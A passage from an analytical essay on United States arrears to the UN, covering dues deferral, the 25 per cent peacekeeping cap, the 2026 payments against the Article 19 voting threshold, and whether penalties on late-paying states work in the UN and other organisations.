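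Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption that members must pay once the Assembly has approved spending by a two-thirds majority, after proper debate and for an apparent UN purpose. If a state later shows that the spending was invalid, its account can be adjusted. In his view, a state may refuse to pay at the outset only as a "last resort right", when the spending is invalid beyond reasonable doubt.

He was less sure about activities that the UN may carry out but has no duty to, including, in his view, many of its social and economic programmes. He doubted whether a state that had voted against one of these had to help pay for it. He had even more doubt about grants for aid or relief, because payment is the only action such a resolution recommends, and compulsory dues would turn that recommendation into an order. He counted peacekeeping as one of the UN's essential duties, so in his view the Soviet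 and French refusals were among the hardest to justify.

Winiarski allowed objecting states more freedom to reject acts they considered invalid. International law usually has no tribunal that can declare an act void, so a state that believes an act is invalid has to reject it itself. He considered this a grave step, for exceptional cases only, but thought that even a loyal member might have no other way to protest. He also cited a report from the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter. The report said that an organ's interpretation of the Charter would not be binding if it was "not generally acceptable". In his view, so many states were refusing to pay that nobody could call this interpretation accepted.

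The two judges disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk while the law is uncertain. Fitzmaurice would have the state pay first and argue afterwards, while Winiarski would let it withhold payment. Fitzmaurice's rule is much safer for an organisation that has salaries to pay. But no court can order a later adjustment, so a state that pays under protest may never get its money back.

The 1965 settlement probably did not create a legal right to withhold. Winiarski accepted that states can change a treaty rule through practice, but only if they introduce the practice without opposition, and members had disputed these bills since 1956. The Assembly never declared the debts void, and Rusk had opposed writing them off. Goldberg's "strong and compelling reasons" are a political standard, since a government can rely on them without arguing that the spending was unlawful. Even Winiarski would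 have required that argument.

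## How the United States withholds its dues

On 30 September 2026 the United States owed the UN $4.26 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of this, $1.31 billion was for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. American governments have built up the debt in several ways, some of them 40 years old. Some of the money usually arrives a few months late, but US law forbids the State Department to pay some of it.

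### Paying most of a year late

President Reagan withheld UN dues in the 1980s, and the State Department has deferred payment of certain assessments ever since. The Congressional Research Service says this delays some payments by a year. The UN's regular-budget bill is due around early February, but the US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so the US can make a deferred payment with the following fiscal year's money.

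Deferral saved the United States money only once, when it moved to the later schedule. Since then it could pay a full bill every year and still leave the UN without most of a year's American dues for much of each year. For 2026 those dues are $767 million. This debt rises in January and falls when the payment arrives, but it does not grow from year to year. If the payment arrives by 31 December, the bill does not become arrears or count under Article 19.

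On 30 September 2024, the United States owed $995 million to the UN regular budget, not much more than one year's bill and roughly what deferral would produce. A year later it owed $1,495 million, according to the United Nations (2025), and deferral cannot explain the increase.

### The 25 per cent cap

In 1994 Congress capped US contributions to UN peacekeeping at 25 per cent of the total. The UN still bills the United States at the rate the General Assembly sets, and the difference goes unpaid. On a peacekeeping budget of $5 billion, the yearly shortfall is:

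| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| UN bill at 26.15 per cent | 1,307.5 million |
| Most that US law allows, at 25 per cent | 1,250.0 million |
| Shortfall | 57.5 million |

The State Department applies the cap to each mission separately. Guaglianone's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), which the department sent to Congress, gives the example of a new UN support office in Haiti, estimated to cost $300 million in its first nine months. The UN would bill the United States $78.3 million, of which the department could pay $75 million. The department calculated that the cap would keep it from paying $55.2 million across all the missions it lists for 2025–26. It had forecast $105.8 million for the year before, because the US rate was then higher, at 26.9 per cent. The UN's new scale has therefore roughly halved the gap without any change in American law.

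Unlike a deferred payment, the shortfall from the cap stays on the UN's books until Congress allows the department to pay it. UN credits do not reduce it, because the department counts them towards the 25 per cent. But at $57.5 million a year, the cap would take 51 years to produce a debt of $2.95 billion, and it has existed for only 32. The shortfall was larger in some of those years, so the cap probably accounts for a good part of the older debt, but it cannot account for the rapid growth since 2025.

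### Objections to particular activities

The United States also deducts its share of the cost of activities it opposes. The US government calls these deductions "policy-based withholdings". In August 2026, Pamuk and Farge (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* that they came to about $153.4 million, including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council and money for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Laws from the 1990s also bar US funding for any UN body that admits the Palestinians as a full member, which is how the United States lost its vote at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency.

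Withholding dues from the regular budget does little direct harm to the target. Members' dues go into a common pool, so when the United States withholds $10.6 million because of the Human Rights Council, the UN has $10.6 million less to spend across the whole regular budget.

In peacekeeping, where each mission has its own bill, the United States can choose more precisely. The November 2025 letter listed what the State Department would pay towards each mission's bill for July 2025 to June 2026:

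| Mission | US bill | Planned payment | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti support office | $78.3 million | $75.0 million | 96% |
| Lebanon | $158.3 million | $139.6 million | 88% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | $251.2 million | $214.0 million | 85% |
| Cyprus | $9.5 million | $5.1 million | 54% |
| Golan Heights | $19.9 million | $8.3 million | 42% |
| Central African Republic | $339.4 million | $113.5 million | 33% |
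| Abyei | $89.3 million | $28.7 million | 32% |
| Western Sahara | $20.4 million | $6.0 million | 29% |
| South Sudan | $342.9 million | $93.6 million | 27% |
| Kosovo | $13.2 million | 0 | 0% |

The first three missions received nearly everything that remained payable after the cap and credits. For most of the others, the department planned partial payments that followed their mandates' expiry dates. This gives the United States two chances to influence a mission: it can threaten a veto when the Security Council renews the mandate, and it can decide afterwards how much of the bill to pay.

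### Money in exchange for reform

Congress and the president both attach conditions to UN funding, and their conditions can differ. Congress usually approves a lump sum for dues to many international organisations, which lets the executive branch decide which to pay and when. For 2026 Congress also told the State Department to hold back 10 per cent of the money for certain UN entities until the Secretary of State reported progress on matters such as audits, whistleblower protection and vetting staff for terrorist links.

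In April 2026 the administration reportedly set its own conditions, telling other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its dues that year if the Secretary-General changed the staff pension system and cut more senior posts, among other things, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

In principle, a debt of this kind disappears when the UN meets the condition. But the Secretary-General cannot meet some conditions alone, because changes to salaries and assessment rates need the agreement of other members. Organisations may refuse to meet others. Congress wanted every international organisation that receives US money to sign an agreement giving American auditors access to its financial data, and in June 2026 the State Department reported that no UN entity had signed one.

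The model for this approach is the Helms–Biden agreement, a 1999 US law named after Jesse Helms, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Joe Biden, its senior Democrat. The United States then owed large arrears and risked losing its Assembly vote. The law offered to settle the debt for $926 million, by paying $819 million and writing off $107 million that the UN owed the United States. The UN thought it was owed considerably more. Congress wanted the disputed remainder put in a separate account that would not count under Article 19.

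Congress divided the settlement into three stages. Before the first $100 million could be paid, the State Department had to certify, among other things, that the UN had not taxed Americans, created a standing army or charged the United States interest on its arrears. The United States paid this money in December 1999, in time to keep its vote for 2000. The second stage was worth $582 million, including the write-off. In return, Congress demanded that the Assembly cut the US share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent and its share of peacekeeping from about 30 to 25 per cent.

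In December 2000 the Assembly set the regular-budget ceiling at 22 per cent, as Congress had demanded, but lowered the US peacekeeping share only in steps, starting at about 28 per cent. Other governments had already fixed their budgets for 2001, so the American media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover that year's gap. Congress then relaxed its peacekeeping condition to 28.15 per cent and released the $582 million in October 2001, a few weeks after the 11 September attacks. The last $244 million came later.

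The Assembly agreed to a lasting cut of three percentage points in the US rate, and in return the UN received part of the money it was already owed. At the size of the 2026 budget, the cut saves the United States about $104 million a year. The payments cleared much of the old debt, but nothing in the deal ensured that the United States would pay its later bills on time. The deal was a success for American negotiators, and Schaefer (2026), in *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, calls it the most prominent example of successful withholding. It also showed that a member with a large enough debt to the UN could obtain a lower rate.

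### What changed in 2025

Earlier US administrations withheld part of the country's dues or paid late. In 2025 the second Trump administration stopped most payments while it reviewed every international organisation the United States belonged to or funded. The president's February 2025 order allowed 180 days for the review, but the White House did not announce its first large batch of decisions, to leave 66 organisations, until January 2026.

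In July 2025, at the president's request, Congress cancelled $201.8 million from the account that covers the UN regular budget and other organisations' dues, and $361.2 million from the peacekeeping account. For the 2026 fiscal year, the administration asked for 83 per cent less for the first account and nothing for the second, citing "ongoing mission failures" and "disproportionately high" US assessments. Congress did not cut that deeply, and both houses agreed to fund UN programmes that the White House wanted to eliminate, according to Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes*.

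For fiscal 2025 Congress originally provided $1,234 million for peacekeeping, enough to cover the $1,230 million that the State Department calculated it could lawfully pay after credits and the cap. The department planned to pay $684 million. The remaining $547 million is ten times what the cap left unpaid that year. Besides the money that Congress had cancelled, the department treated another $392.5 million as unavailable because the president had proposed cancelling it.

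The United States almost completely stopped paying toward the regular budget. The UN billed it $826.9 million for 2025, according to the United Nations' *Assessment of Member States’ advances to the Working Capital Fund for 2025* (2025). Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026) reported that the US debt was $2,196 million in early February 2026, including $767 million for that year. The remaining $1,429 million equals the full 2025 bill plus about $600 million from before 2025.

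### The payments of 2026

The first payment came soon after Guterres's January warning of financial collapse. On 8 February Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, promised an "initial tranche" that would be a significant "down payment on our annual dues", according to the Daily Times (2026). The United States paid about $160 million within days. The UN called this a partial payment of past dues, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Pays $160 Million of More than $4 Billion Owed to UN* (2026). The descriptions differ because the UN's rules require payments to go towards the oldest debts first.

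The General Assembly's side responded that every member must pay in full and on time, and that the US payment of $160 million was "clearly not the full amount", according to UNN's *US paid less than 5% of UN contributions*.

On 4 August the State Department notified Congress that it would pay $725 million towards the regular budget. It also planned to pay $125 million for the operations in Haiti and the Congo (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). The UN received $102 million for peacekeeping on Friday 11 September and the $725 million on Tuesday 15 September. Farhan Haq, a UN spokesman, confirmed both payments at a briefing the next day and said that the United States was no longer at risk under Article 19 in 2027 (RYT9).

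The UN's published figures for the regular budget fit together almost exactly:

| 2026 | US payment | US debt to the regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | – | $2,196 million |
| Mid-February | $160 million | $2,036 million |
| 15 September | $725 million | $1,312 million |

Because the UN applies payments to the oldest debts first, the $885 million went entirely towards bills from before 2026. About $545 million of those older bills remained unpaid, as did the whole $767 million bill for 2026.

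### How close the United States came to losing its vote

In January 2027 the UN will compare US arrears with what it billed the United States in 2025 and 2026. The regular-budget bills are known to within about a million dollars. The peacekeeping bills have to be estimated by applying the US rates to a budget of $5.4 billion until June 2026 and $5.1 billion after that.

| Bill to the United States | Amount |
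|---|---|
| Regular budget, 2025 | $0.83 billion |
| Regular budget, 2026 | $0.77 billion |
| Peacekeeping, 2025 | about $1.41 billion |
| Peacekeeping, 2026 | about $1.37 billion |
| Tribunals, both years | about $0.01 billion |
| Threshold | about $4.4 billion |

The staff levy credit gives other members extra room on the regular budget, but not the United States. The UN uses the American share of the levy to refund staff who have to pay US income tax, so the country's gross and net bills are the same.

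Before the September payments, the US owed about $5.09 billion, roughly $0.7 billion over the threshold. The two payments, totaling $827 million, reduced the debt to $4.26 billion, perhaps $0.1 billion under the threshold. The larger payment of $725 million would alone have left the debt at about $4.36 billion, so close to the threshold that the US may have needed the smaller peacekeeping payment to get under it.

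The estimate could be wrong by $100 million in either direction. It leaves out the Haiti office, and including it would raise the threshold. It also assumes that the UN had sent nearly all of the year's peacekeeping bills by the end of September. Any bills sent later in 2026 would add to the debt but are already counted in the threshold, so they would narrow the margin. Haq's statement is better evidence than any outside calculation, since the UN knows exactly what it has billed.

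In casquebleu's *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* (2025), former UN official Eugene Chen forecast that US arrears could exceed $5.3 billion in 2026 and that the United States might have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. Both figures were close. Without any payments in 2026, the debt would have been about $5.25 billion, and the United States made three payments that year totaling $987 million.

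Chen was wrong about what the government would do with that information. He thought it was highly unlikely to pay so much and expected it to lose its vote in 2027 or 2028. In August 2026, after news of the planned $725 million payment, he still told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January unless it paid more.

His forecast may still prove right for 2028. Like any debtor at the limit, the United States now has to pay about a year's bills each year to avoid exceeding it. To keep its vote in January 2028, it would need to pay roughly $2.1 billion during 2027, more than twice what it paid in the first nine months of 2026. Chen made this point in 2025, and it still holds after the September payments.

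### What the timing says about motive

RYT9's headline interpreted the payment as made in the hope of keeping the United States' vote, but neither Haq nor the State Department said so. The department did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about the reasons for the payment in August.

The size of the payments is the best evidence for the headline's version. The United States owed $5.09 billion, paid enough to get slightly below a threshold of about $4.4 billion, and then stopped, at least until the end of September. Schaefer had warned Congress in April that the country might lose its vote in 2027 and was unlikely to get an exemption, so officials should have known about the deadline.

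But $725 million is also a little less than one year's regular-budget dues, so the US could simply have been paying for one year, minus the activities it objects to. The timing has other possible explanations too. Article 19 required the money only by the end of December. The US paid in September, the month of President Trump's speech to the General Assembly and two weeks before the US fiscal year ended. In May, the UN had warned that its regular-budget cash would cover its legal obligations only until mid-August.

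The United States may also withhold its dues to press for reform. Dunyo's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the State Department had made the payment conditional on further reforms and spending cuts. By then the UN had abolished thousands of posts, so American officials could present the payment as a reward for those cuts.

The record shows that the United States' payments kept its vote, but not that it paid for that purpose. At most, the evidence suggests that Article 19 probably influenced how much the country paid. Late 2027 will be a better test, because keeping the vote will then cost far more than one year's regular-budget dues.

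### Why the totals differ

News reports in 2026 put the US debt at between "nearly $4 billion" and $5 billion. Much of the variation comes from differences in the dates of the figures. On 21 August, Reuters reported a debt of more than $4 billion, using figures the UN had published in May, while the Associated Press reported about $5 billion. The higher total is consistent with the addition of new peacekeeping bills, which the UN sends out from July.

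Debts for closed missions also make the reported totals confusing. In February some reports put the US peacekeeping debt at $1.8 billion and others at $2.4 billion. The higher figure included past missions, and the lower one probably did not. After the September payments the United States owed $2.38 billion for active missions and $528.3 million for closed ones, according to Karymova (2026), in *Дюжаррик*. These add up to $2.91 billion, about $40 million less than the Congressional Research Service's total for the end of that month. The difference is close to what the United States owes the tribunals, so the larger total may include that debt.

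The US government also says that it owes much less than the UN claims, and it does not recognise some of the arrears. The State Department's accounts list the money above the 25 per cent cap as "not payable", while the UN still counts it as debt. Because the United States defers its payments, the UN also counts a bill as unpaid for months before an American official working to the US fiscal year would regard it as late.

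These disagreements can account for only part of the debt. About $2.8 billion would remain even after excluding all debt for closed missions, the $153.4 million in policy-based withholdings and the entire regular-budget bill for 2026. Some of that is cap debt on active missions, but American law must have allowed the government to pay most of it.

### The case for withholding, and the reply

Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, presented the critics' argument to a House subcommittee in April 2026. The UN charges the United States about $2.2 billion a year for its regular and peacekeeping budgets, more than it charges 184 other members combined. The members with the smallest assessments each pay less than $40,000 to the regular budget but have the same vote in the General Assembly.

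His figures support a stronger complaint than the one he makes. Without China, the Group of 77 still has about 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority if they all vote together. These members pay 11 per cent of the regular budget and 4.3 per cent of peacekeeping costs. In theory, they could therefore approve the whole regular budget without any votes from the states that pay the rest of it.

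In practice they rarely try, because the Assembly nearly always adopts its budget by consensus. The argument is also much weaker for peacekeeping, which makes up about two thirds of the US bill, because the United States can veto any mission. It can hardly say that others imposed the cost when it votes for a mission and then leaves most of its share unpaid.

Schaefer adds that the United States is generous with voluntary contributions. In 2024 it gave the UN system $11 billion in voluntary contributions on top of $3.2 billion in dues, while China gave $265 million on top of $2.2 billion. This is a fair answer to the charge that the United States is a free rider. But voluntary money goes mostly to relief and development agencies and does not pay UN staff in New York or soldiers in South Sudan.

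The legal reply to the critics is that the United States ratified the UN Charter in 1945, so its dues are a treaty obligation. An act of Congress can stop the State Department from paying, but it cannot reduce what the country owes. Goldberg's reservation of 1965 probably did not change that. According to the United Nations (2026), the Group of 77's spokesman said in May 2026 that one member owes a disproportionate share "despite having the capacity to pay".

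The United States is clearly still legally obliged to pay what the General Assembly bills it, because it accepted the rules under which the Assembly issues the bill. Being assessed a high share while having only one vote is a reason to negotiate a different scale, as the United States did in 2000.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that withholding gets results. Schaefer credits it with the largest budget cut in the UN's history, the loss of more than 2,900 posts and a 15 per cent reduction in peacekeeping spending. It is hard to tell how much of this came from American persuasion and how much from a lack of cash, because the UN would have had to cut spending whatever the United States wanted. Still, the Assembly accepted a smaller budget that many of its members disliked, and the lower US rate set in 2000 has lasted a quarter of a century.

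Even so, Schaefer objects to how the administration used its leverage in 2025. He told Congress that organisations had become used to late American payments but that "no payment at all is very disruptive", and that the long review had weakened US influence. He wants the government to publish its demands and pay arrears as the UN meets them. Some members of Congress doubt that withholding helps at all. They argue that a country in arrears finds it harder to win support for its reforms, and that China or Russia may fill the gap.

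## Whether penalties make states pay

Penalties probably make some governments pay, mainly those that have the money and care about what they would lose. It is unknown how much penalties add to the UN's income, because researchers have studied which states pay without separating the effect of Article 19 from other influences. The rest of the evidence comes from how states behave when their arrears are near the limit for losing their vote, and from organisations with different penalties.

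### What the payment studies measure

*Financial contributions to United Nations peacekeeping, 1990–2010* (Passmore, Shannon and Nadeau, 2023) presents data on every member's payments to every peacekeeping operation in those years. Wealthier states, democracies, states more engaged in global trade and states that sent their own personnel were the most likely to pay. The United States and countries in the Americas, Africa and Asia were more likely to fall short. But all these states faced the same penalty, so comparing them cannot show what any of them would have paid without it.

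A later study compares missions instead of countries. Passmore, Oestman and Shannon (2025), in *The Cost of Peace*, covered 42 missions between 1990 and 2023 and measured how much of the money owed to each one arrived in a given year. Missing data reduced their 443 yearly observations to 281 for the main regression. On average, missions fell 28 per cent short. Some of the estimated differences between missions are large:

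| Change in the mission or the conflict | Estimated effect on the share of dues paid |
|---|---|
| Refugees, from the lowest to the highest number observed | From just under 60% to about 90% |
| Peacekeepers killed in attacks, from the lowest to the highest | From over 80% to just over 70% |
| One more country bordering the conflict | Up 3.1 percentage points |
| One more mission running elsewhere | Down 0.9 points |

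The effect of other missions was only weakly significant. Trade and foreign investment in the host country made no clear difference. The pattern suggests governments pay more readily when a war might spread.

These results cannot show the effect of Article 19 either, because a dollar withheld from the Cyprus mission brings a state just as close to losing its vote as a dollar withheld from the South Sudan mission. The study's one useful hint is that, with other factors held constant, the share paid rose until about 2011 and then fell, although the penalty stayed the same throughout. Passmore and colleagues also wrongly state that the UN has never removed a member's vote.

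For *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, Coggins and Morse (2022) built a dataset on Article 19 to explain why countries miss votes in the Assembly. They used roll calls from 1990 to 2014, with up to 355,000 observations of one country at one vote. A country over the arrears limit in January was 20 percentage points more likely to miss a vote that year, or 6 points once they controlled for income, conflict and alliances. Part of this is automatic, since a suspended state cannot vote. The finding is evidence that the penalty takes effect, but not that it makes states pay.

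Domestic politics is a strong alternative to penalties as an explanation for when the United States, the largest debtor, pays. In *Domestic Politics and Participation in International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) examined US funding for 83 organisations and 212 international funds and programmes from 1989 to 2023. Their preliminary results link higher funding to Democratic or more liberal chairs of the congressional subcommittees that handle this money, after accounting for the president's party. If the United States pays more after a new chair takes over, the increase may be unrelated to an approaching Article 19 deadline.

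There is better evidence that the obligation itself matters. Passmore and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Gaibulloev, Sandler and Shimizu, who found that states pay for UN peacekeeping mainly because the UN assesses them for it. But a government can respect a legal duty without fearing the penalty for breaking it, and most states that pay every January were never close to losing their votes.

### Why suspended states are a poor test

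States that lose their votes are often those least able to pay, so their payments after suspension are weak evidence of whether the penalty works. The Central African Republic, Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Somalia were over the arrears limit for nearly the whole period from 1990 to 2021. A simple comparison would show suspended states paying less than others, which could be mistaken for evidence that suspension discourages payment. It would also miss any state that paid in time because it feared suspension, although a deterrent should have most of its effect on such states.

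The number of suspensions rises and falls with the size of the bills. The UN's total assessments rose from about $1 billion in 1990 to $4 billion in 1995, as peacekeeping expanded. The lowest assessment rate was then 0.01 per cent, ten times today's. Coggins and Morse calculate that even the poorest members owed about $400,000 in 1995, but that seems too high because it ignores the peacekeeping discount of up to 90 per cent. With the discount, the figure is nearer $150,000, still a heavy bill for a country like Guinea-Bissau.

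When peacekeeping shrank again, the limit fell too. In early 2000, 52 of the 188 members were over the limit. Seven kept their votes because of hardship and 45 lost them, according to Howard's *UN Bills Not Paid* (2000). One of the 45 was Ukraine, which had just joined the Security Council. UN Watch's *Forty-five countries lose their right to vote at the General Assembly* counts 24 African, 11 Asian, 11 Latin American or Caribbean and 6 Eastern European states among the 52, so none was Western European.

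Between 2019 and 2025, only 8 to 11 states were over the arrears limit each January, though the penalty had not become harsher. The Assembly had cut the minimum rate, given small developing countries better peacekeeping rates and, from 1999, reminded states each year that they could apply for exemptions. Lower bills probably did more than the threat of losing votes to keep poor states under the limit.

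Poverty explains only some late payment, however. In ISHR's records for 2019 to 2025, Nepal, Kiribati and Nauru paid their regular-budget dues within 30 days in most years, and Ukraine did so every year, including after Russia's full-scale invasion. Saudi Arabia and Oman often took until September, and Israel and Mexico often had not paid in full by the end of the year. China and Japan have become much slower to pay since 2019. A penalty could in principle get governments that have plenty of money but pay late to pay on time.

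A more convincing study would use changes in the limit that a state did not cause. When peacekeeping budgets fall, the limit falls too, so a state can move closer to losing its vote even if its debt does not grow. If such states then pay more than similar states whose limit has not moved as close to their debt, the threat of suspension is probably making them pay. The late 1990s and the budget cuts of 2026 would both suit this test.

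### Paying just enough

The best evidence that Article 19 has an effect comes from debtors with a lot to lose. In 1999 the United States was about to go over the limit, partly because its two-year total of assessments had fallen every year since 1996. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the country needed to pay an additional $87 million to keep its vote, assuming it also paid $66 million for new missions in Kosovo and East Timor (GAO 1999). That December the United States paid the first $100 million under the Helms–Biden agreement. In September 2026 it again paid enough to end up slightly under the limit.

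PassBlue's *Politics and Understaffing Delay US Funding to the Main UN Budgets* (2019) reported that Brazil was also at risk of losing its vote. It owed $143 million, and a UN official thought it did not have the money. The International Peace Institute's *Resolving the UN's Financial Crisis* (2020) attributes Brazil's erratic payments to a growing budget deficit and a higher UN assessment. Yet Brazil is not among the states that have lost their votes since 2017, so it must have paid enough to keep its arrears under the limit. This suggests that a government that seems unable to pay can sometimes find the money when a deadline is close.

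Chen (2024), in *The Liquidity Crisis at the United Nations*, writes that several states deliberately keep their arrears just below the limit. He cites a calculation by the Secretary-General that a limit of one year's dues instead of two would have brought in another $262 million from 48 members in 2019. This assumes that all 48 would have paid to keep their votes, which is optimistic. The gain would also have been mostly one-time, since the same states could then have stayed just below the new limit.

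### UNESCO: the United States loses its vote and leaves

UNESCO's rule is similar to the UN's. A member loses its vote in the General Conference, where all members sit, if it owes more than its dues for the current year and the previous one combined.

The United States was paying 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget when the organisation admitted Palestine in October 2011. American law bars funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine, so the United States stopped paying at once. It lost its vote in November 2013 and still did not pay. It kept some influence, since other members re-elected it to UNESCO's Executive Board in 2015.

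The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 owing more than $600 million. When it returned in July 2023, it promised to pay off about $619 million in instalments. Two years later it announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. Under UNESCO's constitution, former members must still pay what they owed on the day they left, but UNESCO has no means of collecting the money.

The United States paid in full before the dispute and paid no dues for years after the penalty. This is weak evidence that losing a vote fails to move a government that is free to choose, because the State Department could not lawfully have paid, however much it wanted the vote back. That changed in December 2022, nine years after the vote was lost and under a different president, when Congress passed a waiver. Influence did eventually matter to Washington, as the Biden administration had argued for the waiver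 on the grounds that America's absence was giving China more influence.

### The Council of Europe: Russia stops paying and gets its way

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its statute lets the Committee of Ministers, where member governments sit, suspend the representation of a member that does not pay. Unlike the loss of votes under Article 19, suspension requires a decision by the other governments.

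In April 2014 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights because of the annexation of Crimea. Russia's legislators stayed away, but its government kept paying its dues for three years. In mid-2017 the government stopped paying and said it would resume when the delegation got its rights back. Russia's dues were about €33 million a year, roughly 7 per cent of the budget, and the Council began planning job cuts.

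By June 2019 Russia was two years behind on its payments to the Council of Europe, and officials were openly discussing suspension. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly voted 118 to 62 to limit its own power to take away a delegation's rights. The Russian delegation returned, and Russia resumed payment.

The terms of the deal suggest that the penalty was not what led Russia to negotiate before the two-year mark, since Russia got what it had demanded and the organisation weakened a sanction to get its money. Money alone might not have been enough to produce the deal, which also had reasons unrelated to the budget. France and Germany wanted to keep Russia in, and a Russian exit would have cut off people in Russia from the European Court of Human Rights.

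The settlement ended in March 2022, when the Council of Europe expelled Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members were willing to lose Russia's dues.

The UN has also made concessions to a large contributor. In 1985, Chen writes, Congress passed the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment, which would have reduced American dues unless the UN made budget decisions by consensus. In December 1986 the General Assembly agreed that its Fifth Committee should seek the "broadest possible agreement" on budgets. Congress got most of what it had asked for but continued to attach conditions to its payments. In both organisations, a major contributor gained more by withholding money than the organisation gained from its penalty.

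### The African Union and the WTO: penalties in steps

Article 19 does not penalise a state that is 18 months behind. Two other organisations start penalising states earlier and add penalties as the debt gets older.

The African Union adopted its present system in November 2018. Coggins and Morse describe three steps:

| Arrears | What the member loses |
|---|---|
| Less than half of the year's dues paid after six months | The right to speak or contribute at meetings |
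| One year | Places on governing bureaus, the chance to host African Union offices, a part in election and human rights observation, and key appointments |
| Two years | All of the above, and the right to take part in meetings |

A member can ask for an exemption if it is unable to pay for reasons outside its control, as at the UN.

The African Union estimated that, before the change, it collected about two thirds of its dues in an average year and about 30 members defaulted in whole or in part. In June 2020 it barred South Sudan from its meetings over a debt of about $9 million. South Sudan was emerging from a civil war and short of money for almost everything, so the selection problem applies here too.

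Comparing payments before and after 2018 would not isolate the effect of the sanctions, because African leaders had also agreed in 2016 to a 0.2 per cent levy on certain imports from outside the continent, to give finance ministries a dedicated source of money for their dues. If a country adopted the levy and then paid on time, the levy may have contributed more than the sanctions, since it addresses inability to pay and a sanction cannot.

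The World Trade Organization (WTO) also starts imposing penalties after one year of arrears. Its members mostly decide by consensus, so losing a vote would mean little, and it withdraws services and privileges instead. A member more than a year behind cannot chair WTO bodies and no longer receives formal documents. Members with longer arrears also face limits on access to the members' website and to training, among other restrictions. Some of these penalties matter a good deal to a small delegation that depends on the secretariat for information.

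Penalties matter much less to a large state. The United States, whose dues make up about 11 per cent of the WTO's budget, had not paid for 2024 when it paused its payments in early 2025, and it fell into the first category of arrears. It had been paying before that under the same rules. The penalties did not prevent the pause, and they can hardly explain it, since it was part of a wider review of American spending on international organisations.

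The WTO also lets members in arrears keep the main benefit of membership. They can still trade on WTO terms and bring complaints against other members. Taking those rights away would be a far stronger threat, but it would also disrupt the trade of every country that deals with the debtor.

Even a mild penalty, if it comes early, forces officials to explain a small embarrassment after six or twelve months, when a single payment can still end it. This is a good reason to prefer penalties that increase in steps, though there is not yet evidence from the African Union or the WTO that they bring in more money.

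### Stronger tools for the UN

The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations*, a September 2026 paper on the next Secretary-General's options, separates reforms by who can make them. The Secretary-General can base the budget proposal on realistic assumptions about payment and refuse donations with harmful conditions. Only member states can do anything about late payment or Article 19.

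The simplest idea is to remove the vote sooner, as the Secretary-General proposed in 2019. The Assembly can change how the UN counts arrears, but the Charter specifies "two full years", so a true one-year limit would almost certainly need an amendment. Two thirds of the members would have to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so the United States could block a rule aimed largely at itself.

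The General Assembly could introduce interest on arrears just by changing the UN's financial regulations. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already charges 3 per cent a year on late dues, rising to 6 per cent after six months. Interest would end the free loan that Article 19 allows. At 5 per cent, the state in the earlier example, with annual dues of 100 and a permanent debt of 199, would owe another 10 every year. If the UN counted interest as arrears, the state would have to pay about 110 a year to keep its vote.

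Charging interest to a state that has stopped paying only increases its uncollected debt. Interest at 5 per cent on what the United States owed in September 2026 would be about $213 million a year. Congress has opposed such charges since at least the Helms–Biden law, which made payment conditional on the UN not charging interest. Poor countries also have reason to object, because those unable to pay their dues could not pay the interest either.

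A supplementary assessment is an extra bill to cover a shortfall. The Assembly could approve one in the same way as the budget, but most of the cost would normally fall on members that had already paid. If a state with a 22 per cent share pays nothing, the others have to pay 28 per cent more than their original bills to fill the gap. The UN would divide the extra bill by the usual scale, so the non-payer would owe 22 per cent of that too, and presumably would not pay it.

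Chen argued on casquebleu in 2025 that a supplementary assessment could avoid charging other members more or rewarding debtors. The UN could have done this by setting the extra bill against credits it was due to return to paying members. The credits reform of June 2026 has since achieved much of the same result by letting the UN hold on to that money.

Advance payments would help when dues are late, but not when they are never paid. Members could also pay more into the UN's reserves, and the International Peace Institute reports that the Secretary-General has requested this too. Larger reserves would require the Assembly's approval and, again, money from governments that already pay.

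Congress could make the most useful advance payment by ending the deferral of American dues. The United States regularly paid early until it phased in the later schedule in fiscal years 1981 and 1983, according to Chen. To return to the earlier schedule, Congress would have to fund two years' dues in one year, at a one-time extra cost of roughly $767 million at the 2026 level. But Congress would be paying this large sum without an additional bill from the UN, and few members would get credit for it at home.

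Limits on recruitment and contracts would affect people other than diplomats. The Assembly could tell the UN to stop hiring citizens of debtor states or buying from their companies. The African Union's ban on appointments is a measure of this kind. Limits on contracts might put some pressure on the United States, because American firms sell a lot to the UN and could complain to Congress.

There are strong objections, though, to denying UN jobs and contracts to people and companies from states in arrears. The Charter makes competence the main consideration in hiring, and job applicants are not responsible for their government's debts. If the UN cannot buy from the best supplier, it pays more. Many states in arrears are also poor countries that have few nationals on the staff and want more, so they would be voting to exclude their own citizens.

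Members have turned down most such ideas before, and Chen complains on casquebleu about the "recycling of old proposals". The proposals fail because many members pay late themselves and would have good reason to vote against a tougher rule. ISHR lists 61 states that often or always have regular-budget dues unpaid at the end of the year, close to the 65 votes that would defeat a budgetary proposal if all 193 members voted. Since the Assembly prefers to decide budget matters by consensus, opposition from a handful of them would usually be enough.

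### Would a harsher penalty drive out a large payer?

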